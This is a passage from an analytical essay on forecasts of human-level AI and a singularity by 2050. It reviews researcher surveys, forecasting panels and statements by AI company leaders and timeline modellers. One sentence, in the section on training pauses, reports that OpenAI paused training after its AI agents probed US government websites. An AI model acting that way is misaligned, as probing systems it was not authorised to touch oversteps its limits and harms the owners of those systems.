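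Low response rates make the other two groups' results hard to interpret. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors answered. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, so about 15 of the hundred are known to have chosen that year or an earlier one. Müller and Bostrom could contact the Greek association only through a mailing list, and about nine in ten members didn't reply.

People who think the question is foolish are probably the least likely to answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to fill in the questionnaire. He called it biased and a waste of time, and thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided".

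Müller and Bostrom checked for this bias by choosing 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the Thessaloniki group and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressing them by personal email. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group gave earlier dates than their group's median, and the one from the Thessaloniki group gave later dates. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but said the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The 25 people who did not reply either time may have been the strongest sceptics.

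Most of these biases would make the respondents look more confident than experts in general, so they strengthen the finding that typical respondents fell short of 90%. But the polls could have missed some confident futurists. Someone who had read Kurzweil and expected a singularity in 2045, but did no research and attended no academic conferences, would probably not have answered any of these polls except Klein's, and Klein didn't ask how sure his respondents were.

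## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels, 2016 to 2026

The polls up to 2014 mostly reached people who attended a conference on AGI or its consequences. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish on machine learning, a much broader group chosen regardless of their views on its long-term future. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has put similar questions to experts and to "superforecasters", people who have predicted world events unusually well in tournaments. Few of these respondents are futurists, but their answers show how unusual 90% confidence would be among people who know the subject.

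### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The first round covered everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. For the fourth, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the results, reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

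The AI Impacts surveys define high-level machine intelligence as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's, which requires only that a machine do most professions as well as a typical person. A machine that meets the AI Impacts definition would be somewhat superhuman but not necessarily superintelligent, since it might outperform the best workers only slightly.

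The forecasts also assume, as Müller and Bostrom's did, that science continues undisrupted.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions into one (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Both steps require judgement, because several curves can fit the same three points but give different probabilities for later dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first round, takes the mean of the individual forecasts, so its 50% year is the year in which the average probability reaches 50%.

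| Survey | Respondents | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Estimated chance by 2050, tasks | Estimated chance by 2050, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors from two conferences | 2061 | 2138 | 41% | 18% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 42% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 53% | 20% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 60% | 24% |

The last two columns are rough calculations that assume the combined forecast follows a log-normal distribution, as Legg's did. For tasks, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 4 and 24 years after the 2023 survey. The spread σ is then ln(24/4)/1.28, or about 1.4. The year 2050 was 27 years away, only 0.08 standard deviations above the median, so the probability is about 53%. The estimates for 2022 and 2024 use the 2023 spreads.

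If opinions had converged by 2024, the true figure for that year could be higher than 60%, but they would have had to converge enormously for it to reach 90%. On a log-normal curve, a forecast that reaches 50% in 2042 and 90% in 2050 would reach 10% in about 2036. In 2023, the combined forecast had given human-level AI a 10% chance by 2027.

The 50% year moved much more between 2022 and 2023 than in the six years before. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds and probably explains much of the change. Different wording can't explain it, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical in the first three rounds. Changes in who was invited may have had some effect on the longer trend, since the team invited researchers from two venues in 2016 and six in 2024.

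An average of 60% doesn't show how many respondents were highly confident. If the 2024 figure is a mean, at most two-thirds of them can have given human-level AI at least a 90% chance by 2050, and only if everyone else gave it no chance. For occupations, where the estimated mean is 24%, the same limit is about 27%. If the highly confident respondents averaged 95% on human-level AI and the others 40%, about 36% of respondents would have been highly confident.

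These respondents may not be typical of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Portfolio mentions that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team drew its sample. If they expect faster progress than other researchers do, the survey dates are too late to represent the whole field.

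When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%. A forecast of human-level AI therefore depends on whether it assumes human survival, though the effect can be small. If a respondent puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 60% and the chance that it causes extinction by then at 10%, assuming survival lowers the first figure only to 0.50/0.90, or about 56%.

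### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some participants when every occupation would become fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2024 survey, the year by which participants gave this a 50% chance was 56 years later than the year for high-level machine intelligence. But full automation in this sense shouldn't come later, because a machine that beats people at every task should also beat them at every job.

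Different participants answered the two questions, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, so this gap need not mean that any respondent contradicted himself. The survey team doesn't know why the answers differ so much, but thinks that the definitions and wording contribute. The word "tasks" may make researchers think of the well-defined problems on which they test their systems, while "occupations" may make them think of nurses, plumbers and judges.

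Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found that small changes in the target can also move dates by decades. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2043 AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and a 50% chance that it could automate 99% of them by 2068.

One of the three conferences was about human-level AI. Its attendees gave earlier dates than those at the other two, with less uncertainty. An earlier 50% year and a narrower spread both make the 90% year earlier, so this is some evidence that people drawn to the subject are more confident, though it doesn't show that they reach 90% by 2050.

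### Beyond human-level AI

High confidence in a singularity also requires confidence about what follows human-level AI, and researchers disagree more about that. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about automating AI research. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, until they became autonomous developers, but their predictions diverged about what would happen after that. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but people can consider a risk severe and urgent without thinking it probable.

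Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers when, if ever, AI would be able to improve itself recursively, with each system helping to create a better successor. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought it already could, 21% expected this within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% thought it would never happen. The sample was small, and respondents chose periods without giving probabilities, so their answers don't show how confident they were.

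The same poll shows why researchers can now be nearly certain about human-level AI without being nearly certain about a singularity. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and about 22% of the researchers thought that it already existed. Those researchers are presumably almost certain that AGI will have arrived by 2050. But only 6% of the sample thought that superintelligence existed, and about 13% thought it would take more than 25 years. Respondents also disagreed about AGI itself, since more than half thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough.

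### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

FRI brought together 169 superforecasters and experts from June to October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity, including AI. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing, and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Because the long-range questions could not be checked until 2050, FRI scored them partly by how well participants predicted the forecasts of other skilled forecasters.

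FRI asked about the arrival of AGI indirectly, by asking whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. It asked separately about "advanced AI", a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and FRI, gives the median answers.

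| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 50% year, advanced AI | 95% year, advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 | 2100 |

The last column gives the year by which the median forecaster was nearly certain the event would have happened. For experts this was 2097, almost half a century after the 2050 deadline in the claim about futurists, even though the event is a much smaller change than a singularity. On the AGI question, none of the three medians reaches 90% by 2100.

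Only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about Bostrom. Just five of them were AI experts, and the others included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. Bostrom's judgement is also an imperfect substitute for the arrival of AGI. He might declare that AGI exists by a looser standard than the forecaster has in mind, or withhold the label long after others have accepted it.

FRI asked more directly in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and participants gave much lower figures. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly as such AI would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert gave it 25%. Only about 26% of superforecasters and 36% of experts thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2070, so at most those shares could have thought it 90% likely by 2050.

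Even these answers should not count as settled opinions. In the same follow-up, 38% of superforecasters and 61% of experts agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, or by 2072. Some who agreed must have given AGI less than an even chance by 2070. They may have read "will arise" as "could well arise", or not worked out what their answers implied. FRI offered no rewards for accuracy in the follow-up, so they had less reason to check.

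Forecasters in the tournament gave many of the same reasons that futurists had argued over. Those who expected AGI sooner cited recent progress and the possibility that larger models would keep improving. Those who expected it later cited shortages of training data, diminishing returns, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns. Some also cited the failed predictions of Kurzweil and others. Forecasters on both sides cited war, because it might start an arms race in AI or interrupt the research.

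Forecasters also named a catastrophe from some other cause as a reason AGI might come later or never. Their probabilities therefore allowed for such a catastrophe, unlike those in the AI Impacts surveys. This explains only a small part of the difference between the groups. A superforecaster whose estimate was 20.5% would give 60% assuming no catastrophe only if she put the chance of one before 2050 at about 66%.

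Samotsvety, a team known for its results in forecasting competitions, was more optimistic but still not highly confident. In January 2023 it gave AGI a 63% chance by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Its definition required a machine to pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable person who could consult experts.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI now runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public; superforecasters also take part. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, FRI asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

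- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave the event an 80% probability. Asked when it would happen if it happened before 2100, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

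The experts' overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Superforecasters give 40% by 2047, which implies slightly more by 2050. They were far below the experts in 2022, but on this measure the gap has closed.

The year 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. Unlike a condition that civilisation survives, this one excludes every future in which AGI comes later or never, including those in which civilisation is healthy but the problem is too hard. Such a condition can make a very doubtful person sound confident. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance before 2100 and a 9% chance by 2050 is 90% sure that it will come by 2050 if it comes this century. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a misleading summary of an answer that implies a 60% chance of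 no agreed AGI by then.

The 40% is approximate. It multiplies two medians, which need not belong to the same person, as with Müller and Bostrom's poll. It also describes agreement among panelists, who might take years to accept that a system qualifies. Someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2045 could expect agreement only in 2052. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal criticises treating answers about what panelists will say as if they were ordinary probabilities of the event.

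Even without the multiplication, the median answer of 80% for agreement before 2100 limits how confident many of the experts could be. At least half gave 80% or less, so they couldn't have given the same event 90% by 2050 without contradicting themselves. Some of the others may have, because the panel disagrees widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%.

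Assuming that no catastrophe prevents AGI before 2050 wouldn't bring the typical expert to high confidence either. For that assumption to raise her forecast from 40% to 90%, she would need to put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 56%. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the next wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, included a separate question on the chance of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

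The panel question closest to the idea of a singularity was about AI's effect on society by 2040. FRI used the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", on which electricity is a technology of the century (level 8), agriculture a technology of the millennium (level 9), and the rise of humans an event of the epoch (level 10). On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9, and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, with 8.5% for level 10.

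A level 10 change, one as large as the rise of humans, would probably count as a singularity, though the scale doesn't measure whether people could have foreseen it. The experts gave such a change an average chance of 11% by 2040, so no more than about 12% of them can have given it at least a 90% chance. If a change as large as agriculture also counts, the average rises to 35% and the limit to about 39%. The limits for 2050 would be higher, but the typical answer is far from certainty.

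Among experts who answered both times, the average expected level had risen only slightly since the summer of 2025, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Metaculus

Anyone can register and forecast on Metaculus, so its users are more self-selected than any of FRI's participants. They forecast much earlier dates for general AI. When the 2022 tournament closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weak form of general AI and 2040 for a stronger one. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives the February 2026 medians as February 2028 and July 2033. By late July, Metaculus's own question list showed August 2028 and October 2032.

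These are 50% dates, and the probability by 2050 depends on how widely the forecast spreads around them. In July 2026, October 2032 was about 6.2 years away and 2050 about 23.5. The chance by 2050 would be about 98% if the forecast for the stronger form had the spread of Legg's answers to Kruel (σ of about 0.67), and about 83% if it had the much wider spread of the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

The Metaculus crowd is therefore the one large group here that may be highly confident of human-level AI by 2050, though not necessarily of a singularity. Some participants in the 2022 tournament thought Metaculus was biased towards early dates for AI.

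### Whether the panels are too cautious

Recent results suggest that the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) underestimate short-term AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best system would solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. FRI had earlier found the same tendency on three other benchmarks.

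The programming example shows a real advance, but the small set of problems makes it look like a sudden jump. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three.

The spring 2026 survey produced a similar surprise. The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Panelists predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of between three and four hours with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

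Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that many people shortened their timelines after a later METR report, so FRI's spring figures may already be out of date, as may the older AI Impacts answers.

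However, short-term accuracy doesn't clearly favour one view of the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's developments about as well as those who expected it later. Over a slightly longer period, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022, which covered other risks as well as AI. Yet the same two groups had differed by 25 percentage points on the likelihood of AGI by 2050.

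Correcting for a few years of underestimation would also change the 2050 figures only moderately. If every date in the FRI experts' spring forecast moved ten years earlier, their probability of agreed AGI by 2050 would rise from 40% to about 53%. That is their original probability for 2060, estimated on a straight line between 40% for 2050 and 60% for 2065. To reach 90%, they would also have to drop most of the 20% probability they give to it not happening this century.

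## Company leaders and timeline forecasters, 2023 to 2026

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several of the best-known people in AI began giving dates for human-level AI well before 2050, some with probabilities of 90% or more. High confidence is now easy to find among company leaders and forecasters, but nearly all of it is about machines that match or exceed people at intellectual work. The same people are usually less sure that an intelligence explosion will follow, and some of their forecasts assume that nobody slows the research down.

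### Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton

Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July that he and other leading AI scientists now believed human-level AI "could be developed" within two decades, and possibly within a few years, but he gave no probability.

In a 2023 set of answers to common questions about AI risk, Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or roughly 2028 to 2043. That August, his *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gave the same range "with 90% confidence", but for human-level AI.

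A 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% on each side, so the first statement implies a 97.5% chance of superhuman AI by 2043. The second implies a 95% chance of human-level AI by then. If Bengio put all his doubt on the late side, these chances fall to 95% and 90%. Either way, he was highly confident of human-level AI by 2050, and he did not make either forecast conditional on survival.

Oddly, he gave the harder event the higher probability. His definition of "superhuman" partly explains this, because it requires only that an AI outperform people on "a vast array of tasks", which could fall well short of superintelligence.

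Bengio may not have meant the figures strictly. In the same set of answers, he allowed that superhuman AI might take many more decades and that there might be a major obstacle nobody had seen yet. He also explained that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his estimate from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. If he had also held the old range with 95% confidence, he went within months from thinking such AI very unlikely in the next 20 years to thinking it almost certain. That is a reason to doubt whether anyone should have been 95% sure of the new range either.

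According to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026), by January 2026 he was describing possibilities ranging from AI that performs most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology reaches unforeseen limits.

In May 2023, Hinton gave the same range as Bengio for human-level AI, 5 to 20 years, but Futurism's *Matter of Time* quotes him as adding "without much confidence". Bengio claimed at least 90% confidence. A news report that gave only the range would be accurate for both men but would omit this difference.

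### Dario Amodei

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In Patel's *Dario Amodei*, a podcast interview from February 2026, he put the chance of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Anthropic describes AI of this kind as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners intellectually and being able to use the same software interfaces as people who work on computers.

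Of the other 10%, he assigned about 5% to disruption from outside the technology, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories. He assigned the other 5% to the possibility that AI never fully masters tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

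His 90% therefore already accounts for the possibility of a war over Taiwan. If no such disruption occurs, the probability rises to 0.90/0.95, or just under 95%. His credence for 2050 should be higher, because he described the disruption as a ten-year delay, which would still allow the AI to arrive by about 2046. Later in the interview he called ten years "a super safe bet" and put the probability at "99%, 95%". He is highly confident, and probably nearly certain, that expert-level AI will arrive by 2050, with or without a survival condition.

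Amodei was much less sure about the next few years. He had a hunch that the country of geniuses would come in one to three years, but he called this "more like a 50/50 thing". Anthropic had officially predicted such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave that prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Both views can be consistent with a 90% chance by 2050.

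Amodei bases his confidence on a view he wrote in 2017, that progress depends on a few basic inputs and hardly at all on clever techniques. The main inputs are computing power, the amount and variety of data, the length of training, and a goal that keeps rewarding improvement. In 2019 he saw perhaps a 50% chance that this would lead to something like the country of geniuses. He became more confident as larger models kept improving. He says reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, now shows the same steady gains.

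Patel was not convinced that this would be enough. He said a new employee gets much better over six months by learning an employer's needs and tastes, and current models don't learn on the job like that. He also mentioned a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI tools but were actually about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that a model can take in a million words at once, which might take a person days or weeks to read. He thought this and broad training might be enough for the country of geniuses, but added "I don't know for sure". He also thought companies had a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two.

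It is less clear that Amodei expects a singularity. He describes a "soft takeoff" in which AI speeds up AI research by a gradually growing amount. In early 2026 he put the gain from coding models at 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He mocked the idea that machines would surround the sun with solar collectors nanoseconds after they began to improve themselves. He expects AI to cure diseases, but thinks factories, regulators and large companies will take time to use its discoveries.

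Amodei thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year. If that growth began in 2030, the economy would be 7 to 38 times as large by 2050. Few people would deny that this is a transformation, but Amodei is willing to describe it in some detail beforehand, so it isn't clearly a change that nobody could foresee. He is probably highly confident of a singularity by 2050 in the looser sense of accelerating change, but his interview doesn't show that he is highly confident of one in Vinge's sense.

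### Jack Clark, Sam Altman and Elon Musk

Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, made a forecast that comes closer to an intelligence explosion. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he saw about a 30% chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60% chance by the end of 2028. That would be the first turn of the feedback loop Good described, but it wouldn't guarantee that later turns would be faster or that the loop would produce superintelligence.

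Clark's figures imply that if no AI has done this by the end of 2027, the chance of one doing it in 2028 is (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 43%. If the chance stayed at 43% each year, the total probability would pass 90% during 2031. But some of his remaining 40% may reflect a worry that present methods can't do it at all. In that case, each year without success should lower his estimate for the next, and the total might still be below 90% in 2050.

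Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. It opens by stating, without hedging, that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building digital superintelligence. But the singularity he describes is gradual, with people getting used to each new wonder before the next one comes. He wrote that the 2030s were "likely" to be wildly different from any earlier time, and gave no probability.

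Based on his essay, Altman can reasonably be called a believer in a singularity before 2050, but the "gentle" singularity he describes is different from Vinge's. Vinge compared the event to the rise of human life on Earth and thought it would end the human era. Someone could agree with everything in Altman's essay and still think Vinge was wrong.

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, tends to give very early dates and call them probable. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year and probably smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The second event would be superintelligence by most definitions. Taken literally, "probably" means he gave it a better than even chance by 2029, so he would likely give it a much higher chance by 2050. But he had also said "probably" about 2025, and at the end of that year Legg gave even "minimal AGI" only a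 50% chance by 2028.

### The AI Futures Project

Company leaders mostly give their conclusions in interviews, while the AI Futures Project, a small research group, publishes a model that others can examine and change. Its members include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years.

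The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages:

1. **From now to an automated coder.** This is an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. The model extends METR's trend in task length and chooses a length that would correspond to full automation. It then adjusts the date for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI itself, and for the possibility that each doubling of task length comes more easily than the last.
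2. **From an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher.** Writing code quickly isn't enough if the experiments are badly chosen. In this stage AI also acquires "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and learn from the results, until it matches the best human researcher.
3. **From a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence.** AI now does all the software research on AI. Progress continues until an AI is as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then until it is superintelligent. The group counts an AI as superintelligent if its lead over the best humans is twice as large as their lead over the typical professional.

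Whether the third stage is explosive depends mainly on two rates that pull against each other. AI gets better at choosing experiments, but good ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that AI's contribution to the speed of research first doubles in time T, and that each later doubling takes b times as long as the one before. If b is less than 1, then, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings take only

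T + bT + b²T + … = T/(1 − b).

With b = 0.7, roughly the value in the group's earlier model, the total is about 3.3T. If the first doubling took six months, the whole series would take 20 months. With b = 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, and the tenth takes about five times as long as the first.

With Lifland's estimates, the new model's typical value of b is 1.2. In 38% of the simulations, b is below 1 and better research taste alone produces an explosion. In the others, the process needs more computing power to keep going, and in some of these it fizzles out. After accounting for factors the model leaves out, such as automated chip production, Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within a year of an automated coder taking over all the coding at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

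Lifland also gave mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 as his 10%, 50% and 90% years, apparently for the automated coder. With a 90% year of 2085, he wasn't highly confident that even this first milestone would come by 2050. A log-normal curve through his 50% and 90% years gives it about a 78% chance by then. The raw model's 90% year was 2062, but he moved it later because he expected the model to contain mistakes he didn't know about.

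Kokotajlo is more confident. In December 2025 he put the chance of no AGI "even in 2050" at 6%, implying a 94% chance that it arrives by then. By AGI he roughly meant AI that matches top experts in virtually every cognitive task. To be 90% sure of superintelligence by 2050, he would have to be about 96% sure that it would follow AGI by that date. The project's charts from January 2026 reportedly showed the probability of superintelligence reaching 90% in 2195 for him and 2165 for Lifland. If those dates reflect their full views and not just the raw model, neither man was highly confident of superintelligence by 2050.

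The public has often thought the group more certain than it is. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that newspapers had portrayed it as confident of a breakthrough in 2027, then reported a delay when its forecast changed. A co-author had described the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as something like the fastest fifth of possible outcomes. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year, but his 50% year was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The group did state without hedging that people would eventually build superintelligence.

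The same post lists the two men's 50% years for AGI back to 2018. Kokotajlo's started at about 2070, fell to 2050 in early 2020 and to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035. Opinion in the wider field moved similarly. In a podcast, Wiblin (2026) describes how short forecasts spread in early 2025, after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, and how forecasts lengthened again later that year. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's 50% year for an automated coder earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

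Swings of a few years hardly affect a forecast for 2050. The change from 2070 to 2027 in under five years matters more, because it shows how far a careful forecaster's view can move. Kokotajlo's 6% has to include the chance that the view will move back toward 2070.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, organisers asked attendees when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2033, and none gave a year later than 2045. Forty-eight of them also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

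The organisers didn't ask for a 90% year, so the implied chance by 2050 depends on the assumed length of the late tail. A log-normal curve through 25% in 2030 and 50% in 2033 gives about 93%, while a late tail as long as Lifland's gives about 76%. The typical respondent may therefore be highly confident of this event by 2050, unlike the typical member of FRI's expert panel.

But the invitations went to leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety, a field people tend to join because they expect powerful AI soon. One attendee complained that guests were chosen partly because they shared a set of ideas, and were then encouraged to read memos by the best-known advocates of those ideas. The result shows what is normal in the field, where high confidence about human-level AI may have become common. The survey had no question about a singularity.

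### Progress as fast as technically feasible

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". The group presented this as a clarification, so it may also apply to the earlier forecasts, including Kokotajlo's 94%. This condition is much stronger than a survival condition, because humanity can survive and science can flourish while companies or governments choose to develop AI more slowly than they could.

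Several companies paused some of their AI training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its AI agents probed US government websites. A forecast that assumed only that no catastrophe would halt science would still have applied during those months, but one that assumed the fastest feasible progress would not, strictly speaking.

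A lasting slowdown in AI development could change a forecast for 2050 a great deal, though pauses of a few weeks make almost no difference. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance of a singularity by 2038, twelve years after 2026, if development continues at full speed. At half speed from 2026 on, the same progress would take 24 years, so she would not reach 90% until 2050. Anyone whose full-speed date falls between 2038 and 2050 would then no longer be 90% confident of a singularity by 2050.

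Her overall credence also depends on how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If she gives AGI by 2050 a 94% chance without a slowdown and 75% with one, and thinks a long slowdown 40% likely, the total is 0.60 × 0.94 + 0.40 × 0.75, or about 86%. She is highly confident if progress doesn't slow, but her overall credence falls short of high confidence, though she may think war or collapse very unlikely.

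Some of these forecasters are trying to bring about a slowdown. On 5 August, eleven days before it published the new forecasts, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. In September, Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman and Musk publicly agreed. If they succeed, the condition will not be met. They may not succeed, since President Trump vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI, and competing companies have a strong incentive to resume work quickly.

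Even without a deliberate slowdown, events have moved somewhat more slowly than the 2025 scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that they were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in December 2027 would come between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The table compares the main forecasts with their conditions. The last column is partly calculated from the dates and probabilities above.

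| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Stated condition | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level or superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, with 90% or 95% confidence | None | At least 90% |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years | None | At least 90% |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI that builds its successor unaided | About 60% by the end of 2028 | None reported | At least 60% |
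| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AGI | 6% chance of none even in 2050 | Perhaps unslowed progress | 94% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | An automated coder | 50% by mid-2032, 90% by 2085 | Perhaps unslowed progress | About 78% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | AI that can do over 90% of roles | 50% by 2033 (median) | None | About 76% to 93% |

### Doubts about the method and the explosion

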